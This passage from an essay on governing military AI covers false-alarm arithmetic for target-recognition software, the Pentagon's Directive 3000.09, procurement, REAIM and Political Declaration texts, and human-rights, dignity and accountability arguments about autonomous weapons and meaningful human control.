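| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The software classifies 9,797 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy. But only 95 of its 293 alarms are right, or about 32 percent. Two out of three vehicles it flags are civilian, because civilian vehicles are so common in the town that 2 percent of them outnumber all the military ones. (Software that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate here.)

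If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *s* the share of those that the software finds, and *f* the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

At a front line where half the vehicles are military, 98 percent of the same software's alarms are correct. To reach even 90 percent in the town, the developers would have to cut the share of non-military vehicles that trigger an alarm from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

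How much a human check helps depends on how carefully the person checks. An analyst who rejects nine in ten false alarms, and no true ones, approves about 115 vehicles, of which 95 (83 percent) are military. A hurried analyst who rejects only half the false alarms approves 194, most of them civilian.

Testers can measure *s* and *f*, compare two products, and find out whether an update has made one of them worse. But to be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, they need to test about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The result also holds only for conditions like those of the test, so it may stop holding as soon as an enemy covers his tanks with farm tarpaulins.

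Developers can make the software more cautious, so that it flags fewer buses by mistake but misses more rocket launchers, which will also kill people. Tests can measure how many more launchers the software misses for each bus spared, but they cannot establish whether that trade-off is acceptable. Someone has to decide that, and the people in the bus have no part in the decision.

A test cannot determine who may be a target, because someone has to label the vehicles before testing begins. An army ambulance is a military vehicle, but deliberately attacking one that is marked and carrying the wounded is a war crime. A tank whose crew is surrendering is not a lawful target either, but a farmer's pick-up with a machine gun bolted to it may be. If the developers label ambulances "military", the software can get a perfect score and still identify ambulances carrying the wounded as targets.

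### Directive 3000.09 as a procedure

The US military's main answer to these problems is an approval procedure. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and his successor Kathleen Hicks signed the current version in January 2023. The directive, titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

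An official who wants to develop a weapon must first determine whether the directive applies. It does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon system.

The official must then decide whether the weapon is autonomous or only "semi-autonomous", meaning that it attacks only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. A missile fired at a column that an officer has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, while a drone released to hunt any tank of a certain model is autonomous and normally needs one.

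Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review:

- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The Phalanx gun fits this description.
- Supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations, again only against objects.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by disabling electronics.

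All other autonomous weapons need approval twice, each time from three senior officials.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within an intended time and area, and takes account of risks to non-targets. Test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. |
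| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Engineers can reprogram it quickly, operators have adequate training, and the legal review is complete. |

The directive requires a weapon that cannot keep to its intended time and area to break off the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define the phrase.

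An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Pentagon officials decide which changes are substantial, but moving an autonomous weapon that used the recogniser from the front line to the town ought to count, since the share of correct alarms falls from 98 to 32 percent without any change to the code.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The Pentagon must now report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon, so the public cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever refused one.

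According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the directive does not ban any weapon or require a human in the loop, a phrase that does not appear in its text. Officials sometimes suggest otherwise. In 2026 one told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

Critics and supporters of the 2023 revision largely agreed about what it did. Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense (2023) said that it imposed no major new limits, but that a flow chart and a working group had turned a vague process into one officials could complete. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the waivers and leaving important terms ambiguous. A clear route to approval encourages careful design, but it also makes autonomous weapons easier to approve.

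The directive also leaves out some relevant agencies and software. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA. Bondar and Mande criticize officials in their CSIS paper for applying the definition of an autonomous weapon only to the drone or missile. They want it to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Even then, the recogniser in the town would not need senior review as long as an analyst approved each vehicle, because even a hurried analyst counts as the operator who selected the target.

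### The overdue revision

Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was not greatly worried about possible changes because he trusts the military to put reliability first. That trust seems reasonable for weapons that jam, crash or hit their own side, but less so for false alarms in a foreign town, where the attacking army suffers little of the harm. Horowitz also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

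In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would do part of this. It would make the directive's review a legal requirement, oblige the military to record the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository for failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to establish that each weapon works as expected against an enemy that adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). With more to test and a third of the money, the office would probably run less thorough tests or rely more on what suppliers report.

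### Weapon reviews and purchasing

Lawyers who review new weapons depend on those tests. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the treaty duty to review new weapons, but its military carries out legal reviews under its own rules. Only a minority of other states are known to review weapons regularly, and they seldom publish the results.

A lawyer can conclude little about the recogniser from its 2 percent false alarm rate alone. The lawyer also needs to know where commanders will use it, how many civilian vehicles they will find there, and what happens between an alarm and an attack. The sensible result might be to approve it for the front line but ban its use for choosing targets in towns. That restriction protects people only if it reaches the soldiers, through training, orders or a setting in the software.

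Armies can deal with some of this earlier, when they buy the system. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that purchasing is where general promises can become obligations. Before inviting bids, a ministry can write requirements that it is able to test. The contract can then settle what the supplier has to deliver and prove, and who answers for a failure. They urge governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test protocols. (Suppliers may also want terms of their own that limit what the military does with a product.)

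For the recogniser, a requirement of "98 percent accuracy" would be nearly useless. A better contract would set separate limits for missed military vehicles and wrongly flagged civilian ones, specify the terrain, and let the army run its own tests on footage the supplier has never seen. Goussac and Boulanin stress the ability to run such tests, because without it a buyer has to rely on the supplier's figures.

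Buying AI quickly makes it harder to test. Traditional purchasing suits large hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. That is too slow for software, and buying in small steps lets testers examine each version. But the Pentagon now wants the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, and it would be difficult to test each one properly for every military use in that time. Trump's memorandum gave officials the same 120 days to speed up purchasing and to submit standard testing methods, so faster purchasing could begin before anyone had tried the tests.

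Even after interviewing officials, Goussac and Boulanin found it "difficult to establish" how far armies apply their principles when they buy AI. In January 2026, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Defense Department and other agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

### Is the technology too new to regulate?

Governments can also use this frame to postpone rules. If military AI is an immature technology, they can argue that they should understand it before regulating it, and that a definition written too early will cover the wrong things. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy outdated within six months. People use competing definitions of "autonomous weapons" and routinely confuse its subcategories, according to a Just Security commentary on the pending revision of the directive.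 Russia and India have used versions of this argument in Geneva as grounds for delaying negotiations.

This argument has some merit because treaties are hard to amend. A protocol that defined autonomous weapons as a kind of drone would already fail to cover the software that coordinates groups of drones.

The Pentagon has worked with a definition of autonomous weapons since 2012. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks kept its central test in 2023, although image recognition had changed greatly over the decade. The definition lasted because it describes the operator's role without specifying the technology. States have also regulated a weapon before it came into wide use, when they banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness in 1995.

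The newness of military AI is a better argument for rules that governments can revise than for no rules. Rounds himself came to roughly that conclusion, saying lawmakers have to keep up as best they can. Trump's order to review the directive every year follows the same logic.

### What the Political Declaration asks

The United States put its approach into an international text, the Political Declaration, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. In the final version, from November 2023, states undertake ten measures. These include carrying out legal reviews, having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, taking steps against unintended bias, and documenting systems so that their own defence staff can audit them. States also agree to train users, give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended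 ways. By the end of 2024, more than fifty states had joined.

Most of this resembles Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. It extends the American approach from weapons to all military AI, but it has no flow chart and doesn't name officials who have to sign.

The two versions of the declaration differ on nuclear weapons. In February the United States proposed that other states adopt the promise it had made with Britain and France in 2022, which covered both "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The November version omitted this clause, possibly because Washington wanted broad support and most of the governments it hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons.

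The change matters most for software that warns of incoming missiles. The February wording would have required people to stay involved in issuing those warnings. The November text keeps only the general measures, so a state could meet its promises by testing the software well, training its users and putting a senior official in charge. These precautions are useful, but they don't require a person to examine the radar data before a warning goes out.

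### From The Hague to A Coruña

The REAIM summits took a similar approach with more countries. At The Hague, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "Call to Action". They recognised that an army may be at a disadvantage if it adopts AI too late, and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI too early, without enough testing. They invited states to draw up national strategies and principles but asked for little else, which may explain why both the United States and China could accept the Call.

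The "Blueprint for Action" agreed in Seoul in September 2024 was more specific. Its roughly 60 endorsers, which included the United States but not China, supported legal reviews, risk assessments, testing and training, and said that people should remain responsible and appropriately involved. They also adopted the nuclear wording that the United States had removed from its own declaration ten months earlier.

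At A Coruña in February 2026, neither did. Only 35 of the 85 participating states endorsed "Pathways to Action", the most practical of the REAIM texts. Its recommendations to governments include:

- testing and, where appropriate, certifying each system for defined uses, and writing these requirements into doctrine and purchasing;
- legal reviews of weapons, and risk assessments that officials update as systems and battlefields change;
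- a training period before operational use, with military users involved in development;
- audit trails, incident reports and clear chains of command, so that investigators can find out who was responsible;
- a responsible national official, such as a chief responsible AI officer;
- voluntary exchanges between states about policies and review methods, and possibly crisis communication lines.

The endorsers also said that decision-support systems should assist human judgement, not replace it, and that the degree of human involvement should depend on the task, the system and the operator's fatigue. They warned that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it. They noted the report of the independent commission that the summits had set up, but did not repeat the nuclear clause from Seoul.

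| Text | United States | China | Separate clause on nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Author | No | Yes |
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | No | Yes |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | No |

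The content of the text does not easily explain the American absence from A Coruña. The Pentagon already requires legal reviews, realistic testing, trained operators and systems that its staff can audit. Endorsing the text also would not require a government to give up any weapon it has, and many of the recommendations are very mild, calling on states to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the appointment of an official.

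### Do engineering terms displace legal duties?

The same error can be both a software fault and a breach of humanitarian law, but the vocabulary of these texts emphasises the fault. Humanitarian law requires an army to distinguish civilians from fighters. In the Political Declaration, states promise to minimise "unintended bias". If software repeatedly mistakes men in one region's traditional dress for fighters, an engineer will call that bias, collect more pictures and update the software. The families of those men might call it an unlawful attack and expect an investigation, which may lead to a court case.

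Directive 3000.09 defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including civilian damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander carelessly reads the evidence, wrongly decides that a bus is full of soldiers, and the weapon destroys that bus, the weapon has worked because it hit the intended target, although the attack may have been unlawful. The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

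Defenders of the engineering approach can reply that legal duties are just as vague, since the rules on precaution and proportionality specify no error rate either. Nobody can say whether a commander should have trusted the recogniser over the town without test results, which a prosecutor could also use to show that the army knew two out of three alarms would be wrong and attacked without checking. The directive and the Pathways text require compliance with the law as well as technical measures, so neither formally replaces legal duties with those measures.

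I find the reply convincing when a measurement is tied to a duty and people outside the programme can see the results. For example, the duty of precaution would be easier to enforce if there were a limit on false alarms in populated areas and a court or parliamentary committee could demand the test results. The existing texts fall well short of this. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Pathways to Action contains any error rates, and the Pentagon does not disclose the results of its reviews of individual weapons.

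## Military AI as a human-rights and humanitarian question

Human rights lawyers and humanitarian organisations start with the person the weapon hits. Suppose an army destroys a baker's van, killing the baker, because its software wrongly flagged the van as a target. An engineer would count a false alarm, but a human rights lawyer would ask who decided to kill the baker, what that person knew, and what the baker's family can demand from the state.

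The baker's right to life does not depend on a government's goodwill, so people who use this frame find voluntary promises too weak and want a binding treaty. Those who believe that no army could use a weapon without violating that right call for a prohibition, while those who are unsure call for a moratorium until states agree on rules. Both groups also want remedies for victims, such as investigations, trials or compensation. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, for example, contain duties to help survivors.

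### "Losing Humanity" and the call for a pause

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies adopted them. The politics blog Duck of Minerva recalled that critics had until then often lumped such weapons together with remotely piloted drones, and that their objections ranged from poor target recognition to the fear that robots would make wars more likely. *Losing Humanity* opened the campaign for a ban by putting the danger to civilians first, arguing that the weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers, as the law of war requires.

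The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had a steering committee of nine organisations, began in London on 23 April 2013, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*. Five weeks later Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, took the subject to the Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked every state to halt at least the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until there was an international framework for them. He also wanted a panel of experts to propose one within a year.

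Heyns saw the technology's newness as a reason to regulate it, though others claimed it was too new for that. Before a weapon exists, he wrote, people know little about its risks, but once armies have it, vested interests may block any control. A pause would let states act between those two stages. He put the burden of proof on governments that wanted to deploy the weapons, though he conceded that some uses could be lawful, such as a system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield.

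He also praised the Pentagon's new Directive 3000.09 as "a form of moratorium". Campaigners read it similarly. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a memo to diplomats from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, described the directive as generally prohibiting the weapons for five to ten years, despite loopholes. Both readings were too hopeful, because the directive let senior officials approve such weapons at any time.

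### How a weapons forum narrowed the question

Twenty-four states took part when the Council discussed the report on 30 May 2013. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium, and Pakistan wanted a treaty like the one against blinding lasers. Only Britain rejected a moratorium outright, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, an advocacy group that shares its name with the treaty clause on weapon reviews. Brazil and France suggested moving the subject to the CCW, and the European Union also preferred an arms control forum. In November, 117 parties to the CCW agreed to hold a first meeting of experts in May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.

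The move made sense because the Council does not negotiate arms treaties, while the CCW includes the main military powers and had already banned one weapon pre-emptively. Brazil, which proposed the CCW, also told the Council that robots should not make lethal decisions, so it was almost certainly not trying to suppress the subject.

But the move changed what diplomats discussed. The CCW's full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", and both tests come from humanitarian law. An autonomous weapon may fire ordinary bullets, which cause no unusual injury, so diplomats focused mostly on indiscriminate effects. The convention also does not apply to riots and similar disturbances, so it excludes most policing.

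In their 2019 article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer found the result of this narrowing in the CCW expert group's report of August 2018. Of the ten possible guiding principles it listed, five were legal and none mentioned human dignity. The narrowing has also reached organisations that hold broader views. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and assists victims of war, has long raised ethical objections to autonomous weapons. Yet its 2026 paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, submitted to support the states' discussions, excludes accountability, ethics, policing and human rights law from its scope.

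Human rights bodies have continued to issue their own reports on the subject. They and the campaigners rely on four arguments, which are easy to confuse because one bad strike can illustrate them all.

### The right to life

Killing an enemy soldier with an autonomous weapon in a lawful attack does not violate his right to life, because humanitarian law determines which battlefield killings are arbitrary. In war, the right-to-life argument therefore adds little to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

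Human-rights reasoning could even support the use of autonomous weapons. Heyns noted that a soldier may shoot at a figure they cannot see clearly out of an instinct to survive, whereas a machine could move closer and fire only if the figure fired first. He added that if such machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, states might be obliged to use them.

The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a stronger version of this argument, which Heyns also reports. He thinks that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to decide whether to use lethal force, so any killing without such a decision would be arbitrary, however accurate the weapon. This avoids the awkward concession, but critics can reply that it assumes what it needs to prove. No treaty states the requirement in those words, and Israel denies that it exists.

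The right to life does add a burden of proof in war. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in 2018 that states should not develop autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement and put them into operation unless it is clear that their use conforms with Article 6, on the right to life. Under that standard, a government that does not know how often its recognition software wrongly flags civilians as targets has to find out before it attacks.

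### Human dignity

The dignity argument also protects soldiers. Heyns called it an overriding consideration. If it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, then no level of technical competence can make it right. With its steps made explicit, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every person has a dignity that others must respect, and an enemy soldier keeps his even when the law permits killing him.
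2. Killing someone is compatible with his dignity only if a human being decides to do it, understands what taking a life means, and accepts responsibility.
3. An autonomous weapon strikes a person because sensor data match a stored profile. No human decides to kill that person, and the machine understands nothing.
4. Therefore, killing people with autonomous weapons violates their dignity, even if every one of them is a lawful target.

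The argument is valid, and few governments would publicly deny the first premise. The third premise is true of many autonomous weapons, though less clearly true of one that an officer launches at a platoon he has just seen. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

The usual objection is that a soldier killed by a machine is no worse off than one killed by a person, and that human killers can be sadistic, which no machine is. Rosert and Sauer give two replies. The first, which they take from Asaro, is that a death nobody decided on is meaningless and arbitrary, and that the weapon reduces its victim to a data point. The second is that if no soldier carries the burden of having killed, members of the society that does the killing risk losing touch with democratic and humanitarian norms.

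The first reply mostly restates the second premise, which may rule out too much. An artillery crew that shells a wood at night does not consider the particular people in it. Either artillery violates dignity as well, which almost no state accepts, or dignity requires only that an officer decide to attack whoever is in that wood at that time. But an officer who launches a drone to attack infantry in a small area for ten minutes has made much the same decision. The dignity argument is then much stronger against a weapon that searches a whole province for a week than against the ten-minute drone.

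The reply about society is more persuasive, but it is a prediction, and it concerns the attackers' character more than the victim's dignity. It would also count against remotely piloted drones if they make killing easier to ignore.

Heyns also argued that the law sets a minimum and that people sometimes do better. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may lawfully shoot him, but may also take him prisoner. A machine built only to meet the legal minimum will shoot every time. Heyns admitted that soldiers also bring "a capacity for depravity" to war, and nobody has measured whether their mercy saves more people than their cruelty kills. His argument is strongest at close range, for instance at a checkpoint, where a soldier, unlike an artillery crew, could have looked at the target and held back.

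Others object that "dignity" has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer answer that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague too. That is fair, but military lawyers have spent decades working out what those two terms require in particular cases and have no comparable body of practice on dignity in combat.

### Discrimination

The argument about discrimination is that errors will harm some groups more than others. Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a submission for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, says that a small group of developers builds its assumptions about gender and race into software, which then amplifies them. The submission draws on the political scientist Ingvild Bode, who argues that bias can be present in the training data, grow through design choices, and become entrenched as people use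 the system and its outputs shape later decisions.

There is good evidence of such differences in civilian software. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people by sex from photographs. Across the three programs, the highest error rate was 34.7 percent for women with darker skin and 0.8 percent for men with lighter skin. Developers have since improved on those programs, but the study shows that a low average error rate can hide frequent errors for one group.

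Suppose an army uses software to find fighters among 1,000 civilian men, of whom 900 come from the lowlands and 100 from a highland minority. The software wrongly flags 1 percent of the lowlanders and 8 percent of the highlanders as fighters.

| | Civilian men | False alarm rate | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowlanders | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Highlanders | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.7% | 17 |

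A test report that gives only the average, 1.7 percent, would not show that a highlander is eight times as likely as a lowlander to become a target.

Testers can correct this by measuring each group separately, so the discrimination argument supports a concrete rule. It is a weaker argument for a ban, because developers could meet the objection by equalizing the false alarm rates and still endanger innocent men. If they raised the lowlanders' rate to 8 percent, 80 men would be in danger instead of 17. Even if they instead reduced the highlanders' rate to 1 percent, the software would still flag ten innocent men.

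Some bias comes from the choice of target, and better data won't remove it. If officers set the software to treat every man of fighting age in a district as a fighter, it will apply that rule however accurate its data are. Women's rights organisations object to such profiles for using sex in place of evidence.

Acheson concludes that states should prohibit all military use of AI. That conclusion rests on the League's opposition to war itself, because the discrimination argument does not apply to uses such as forecasting demand for spare parts.

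### Accountability

Suppose an officer sends a drone to hunt armoured vehicles over a wide area, and six hours later it destroys a school bus. No court can punish the drone, so Heyns considered who else might be held responsible. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he failed to punish it afterwards, or if he knew or should have known of it in advance and failed to prevent it. He may not understand the software well enough to have foreseen this strike. There are many programmers, and probably none of them understands the whole system. The manufacturer might owe damages, as the maker of faulty brakes would, but the families would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.

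Heyns concluded from this that using a weapon is unethical and unlawful if nobody can properly answer for what it does. He also listed ways for states to preserve accountability. They could name a responsible person before each use, install recorders and review all footage of lethal attacks, divide responsibility among several people, or rely more on the liability of the state itself.

These measures would close much of the gap, though accountability for human soldiers is also weaker than campaigners sometimes imply. A pilot who bombs a school because of an honest mistake about the target has usually committed no war crime, and the families may get neither a trial nor compensation. Autonomous weapons would add to this existing problem.

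States could also punish the launch itself. An officer who releases a weapon but cannot foresee what it may strike knowingly takes that risk, whatever happens later. The accountability argument therefore strongly supports rules on who may launch which weapon, where and for how long, but it supports a ban only on weapons whose behaviour no officer can predict.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

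In its position of 12 May 2021, the ICRC responded to several of these concerns by asking states to adopt new binding rules that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the others. Its 2026 paper keeps this two-tier approach and explains the legal reasoning.

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon knows only the kind of thing it will strike, whereas one who fires a rifle chooses the target, place and moment. The law still requires the officer launching the autonomous weapon to judge whether the attack is lawful. According to the ICRC, the officer must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and time it is active. The officer can do that only if there are few possible strikes.

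| Proposed rule | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain | Nobody can direct them reliably or limit their effects, so they may be indiscriminate |
| Prohibit weapons designed or used to target people | A person may surrender or be wounded between launch and strike; machines should not decide over life and death |
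| Limit the types of target, for instance to objects that are military by nature | A radar or warship is military all the time, but a house only while fighters use it |
| Limit duration, area and scale | The officer can assess fewer possible strikes more reliably |
| Allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | The weapon has nobody to confuse with a target |
| Require supervision and a way to intervene and switch the weapon off, or to make it destroy or disable itself | Circumstances may change after launch |

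The Phalanx gun could remain in service under these rules as long as its crew supervised it and used it only against missiles. The Harpy attacks a permitted kind of target, but its users would have to limit where and how long it searches and be able to stop it. The anti-personnel mine falls outside China's definition of an unacceptable weapon, but the ICRC's second prohibition covers it because it is designed to go off when a person steps on it.

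According to the ICRC, armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, usually away from civilians and under supervision. Many of the proposed restrictions would therefore write current practice into law, which makes them easier to accept, at least for armies that don't plan to change that practice. The ICRC worries that armies are already loosening these limits on where and against what they use such weapons.

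The prohibition on targeting people is the proposal closest to the dignity argument, but it covers fewer cases. A drone that recognises tanks may kill four people inside one, also without anyone having decided on their deaths. The ICRC would restrict such a drone rather than ban it, because it aims at the vehicle. This distinction is harder to defend on grounds of dignity alone, but it is sensible if the treaty aims to protect people who surrender, since a soldier on foot can raise his hands in front of the camera.

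Decision-support systems are also outside the ICRC's definition, so neither prohibition applies when software recommends people as targets to a hurried analyst who approves nearly all of them. States left some of the ICRC's proposals out of the text they agreed in Geneva in September 2026.

### Police and borders

Human rights law applies in full outside the conduct of hostilities, and the argument from the right to life is much stronger there. The UN's 1990 principles on police firearms require officers to give a clear warning where they can, use less harmful means first, and kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

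A government could mount a gun on a border fence and program it to shoot anyone who climbs over at night. Even if the sensors work perfectly and the gun hits only climbers, every shot violates the right to life, because climbing a fence endangers nobody. Better recognition could make a weapon lawful at a front line, but not at this fence, because identifying someone as a climber does not show whether he threatens anyone's life.

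To do better, a program would have to judge intention. It would need to tell a man raising a phone from a man raising a pistol, and a threat from a bluff, and then consider whether talking might work. Heyns expected autonomous weapons to struggle to meet these stricter requirements. He also feared that governments would use them to suppress demonstrations. Human soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and Heyns repeated the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

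Military equipment does reach the police. In Dallas in 2016, officers killed a gunman with an explosive charge attached to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. An officer made that decision, so the robot was not an autonomous weapon, but the case shows how quickly police can find a lethal use for a machine bought for another purpose. Acheson expects rich countries to use AI weapons against poorer ones, and the rich within a country to use them against the poor through policing and border enforcement.

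Accountability is also simpler here. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that British soldiers who shot three members of the IRA in Gibraltar honestly believed they had to. It still found that Britain had violated the right to life by the way it planned and controlled the operation. A family could bring a similar case about the fence, and the court would not need to identify a guilty programmer.

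Finding a forum for new rules is difficult. A CCW protocol that regulated only use in armed conflict would not apply to the guns on the fence. A treaty that also banned production and transfer would keep such guns from police as well as armies, and states could negotiate one through the General Assembly. Until they do, existing human rights law and national legislation set the limits.

### A campaign changes its message

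The campaigners first called for a pre-emptive ban because of the danger to civilians. Concern for civilians had already persuaded many states to ban landmines and cluster munitions, though only after armies had used them widely. Over the following years the campaigners tried other arguments. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists reports from 2015 on the accountability gap and on blinding lasers as a precedent, from 2016 on meaningful human control, and from 2018 on the Martens Clause. This old provision of humanitarian law protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty does.

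The campaign also came to demand more than a ban. In 2019 it published an outline for a treaty that included a general obligation to keep human control over the use of force. When the ICRC announced its position in 2021, the campaign called it a very significant step. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* endorsed prohibitions on unpredictable systems and on targeting people, along with regulations to ensure human control.

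In 2019, Rosert and Sauer supported new law but thought that the emphasis on civilians was a mistake. Software, unlike a landmine, might one day be able to distinguish a child from a soldier, so each technical improvement would weaken the case. Governments could then settle for restricting the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas. Emphasizing civilians also implies that it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers. Rosert and Sauer proposed to lead instead with dignity, which better sensors cannot restore. They expected the public to respond to this argument, citing polls in which 55 percent of Americans and 71 percent of Germans opposed letting machines make decisions to kill.

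Those polls measured opposition to the weapons but not which argument produced it. Survey experiments have since tested that more directly. Rosert and Sauer also conceded that arguments from dignity have little influence in the CCW, and suggested that campaigners should be ready for the talks to move elsewhere.

Two years later, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and extended their advice from the campaign's message to the design of the treaty. Landmines and blinding lasers are recognisable objects that cause characteristic injuries, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and leaves no particular wound. The term "killer robots" made people think of science fiction, which helped governments to dismiss the talks as premature. Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended a positive duty to keep weapons under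 human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also now advised against leaving the CCW, because the campaign lacked enough influential governments to lead a separate process. They recommended that the campaign press the CCW to take decisions by majority instead.

Their advice on the form of the treaty has held up better than their advice on the forum. Human control and the two-tier approach are now central to the debate, while the CCW still decides by consensus. It is harder to say whether dignity would have made a better slogan, because the campaign never gave up its other arguments. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's guide *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (May 2026) offers campaigners strategies on messages, partners and tactics for what its subtitle calls "challenging times".

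On 25 August 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric combined the moral message with the two-tier demand in a joint appeal published by the ICRC. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Armies have used autonomous weapons against radars and missiles for decades, so the line they meant was between targeting objects and targeting people. Drones had reportedly already crossed it, but neither organisation had confirmed the use of such weapons in battle, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

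Guterres and Spoljaric called for specific prohibitions and restrictions rather than a blanket ban, as they had in their first appeal in October 2023. At that time they wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, as UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported. When they repeated the call, states had not yet agreed to start negotiating one.

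## What meaningful human control requires

Guterres, the ICRC and the campaigners all want a treaty that keeps people in control of weapons, but this does not settle how much control is enough. The usual term for the standard, "meaningful human control", came out of an argument about British policy.

On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier his ministry had issued a doctrine note saying that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. According to the note, this would be legal if the software properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) explained that the minister's promise did not rule out such an aircraft, because someone sets limits on the mission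 of even a fully autonomous weapon, and a minister could therefore describe almost anything as under human control.

The group therefore asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The people planning an attack would need information about the area, the weapon's effects and the reason for suggesting each target. A person would have to start the attack deliberately, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the result. A single attack could hit several objects, but control would no longer be meaningful if a weapon went on to further attacks that each needed a new assessment.

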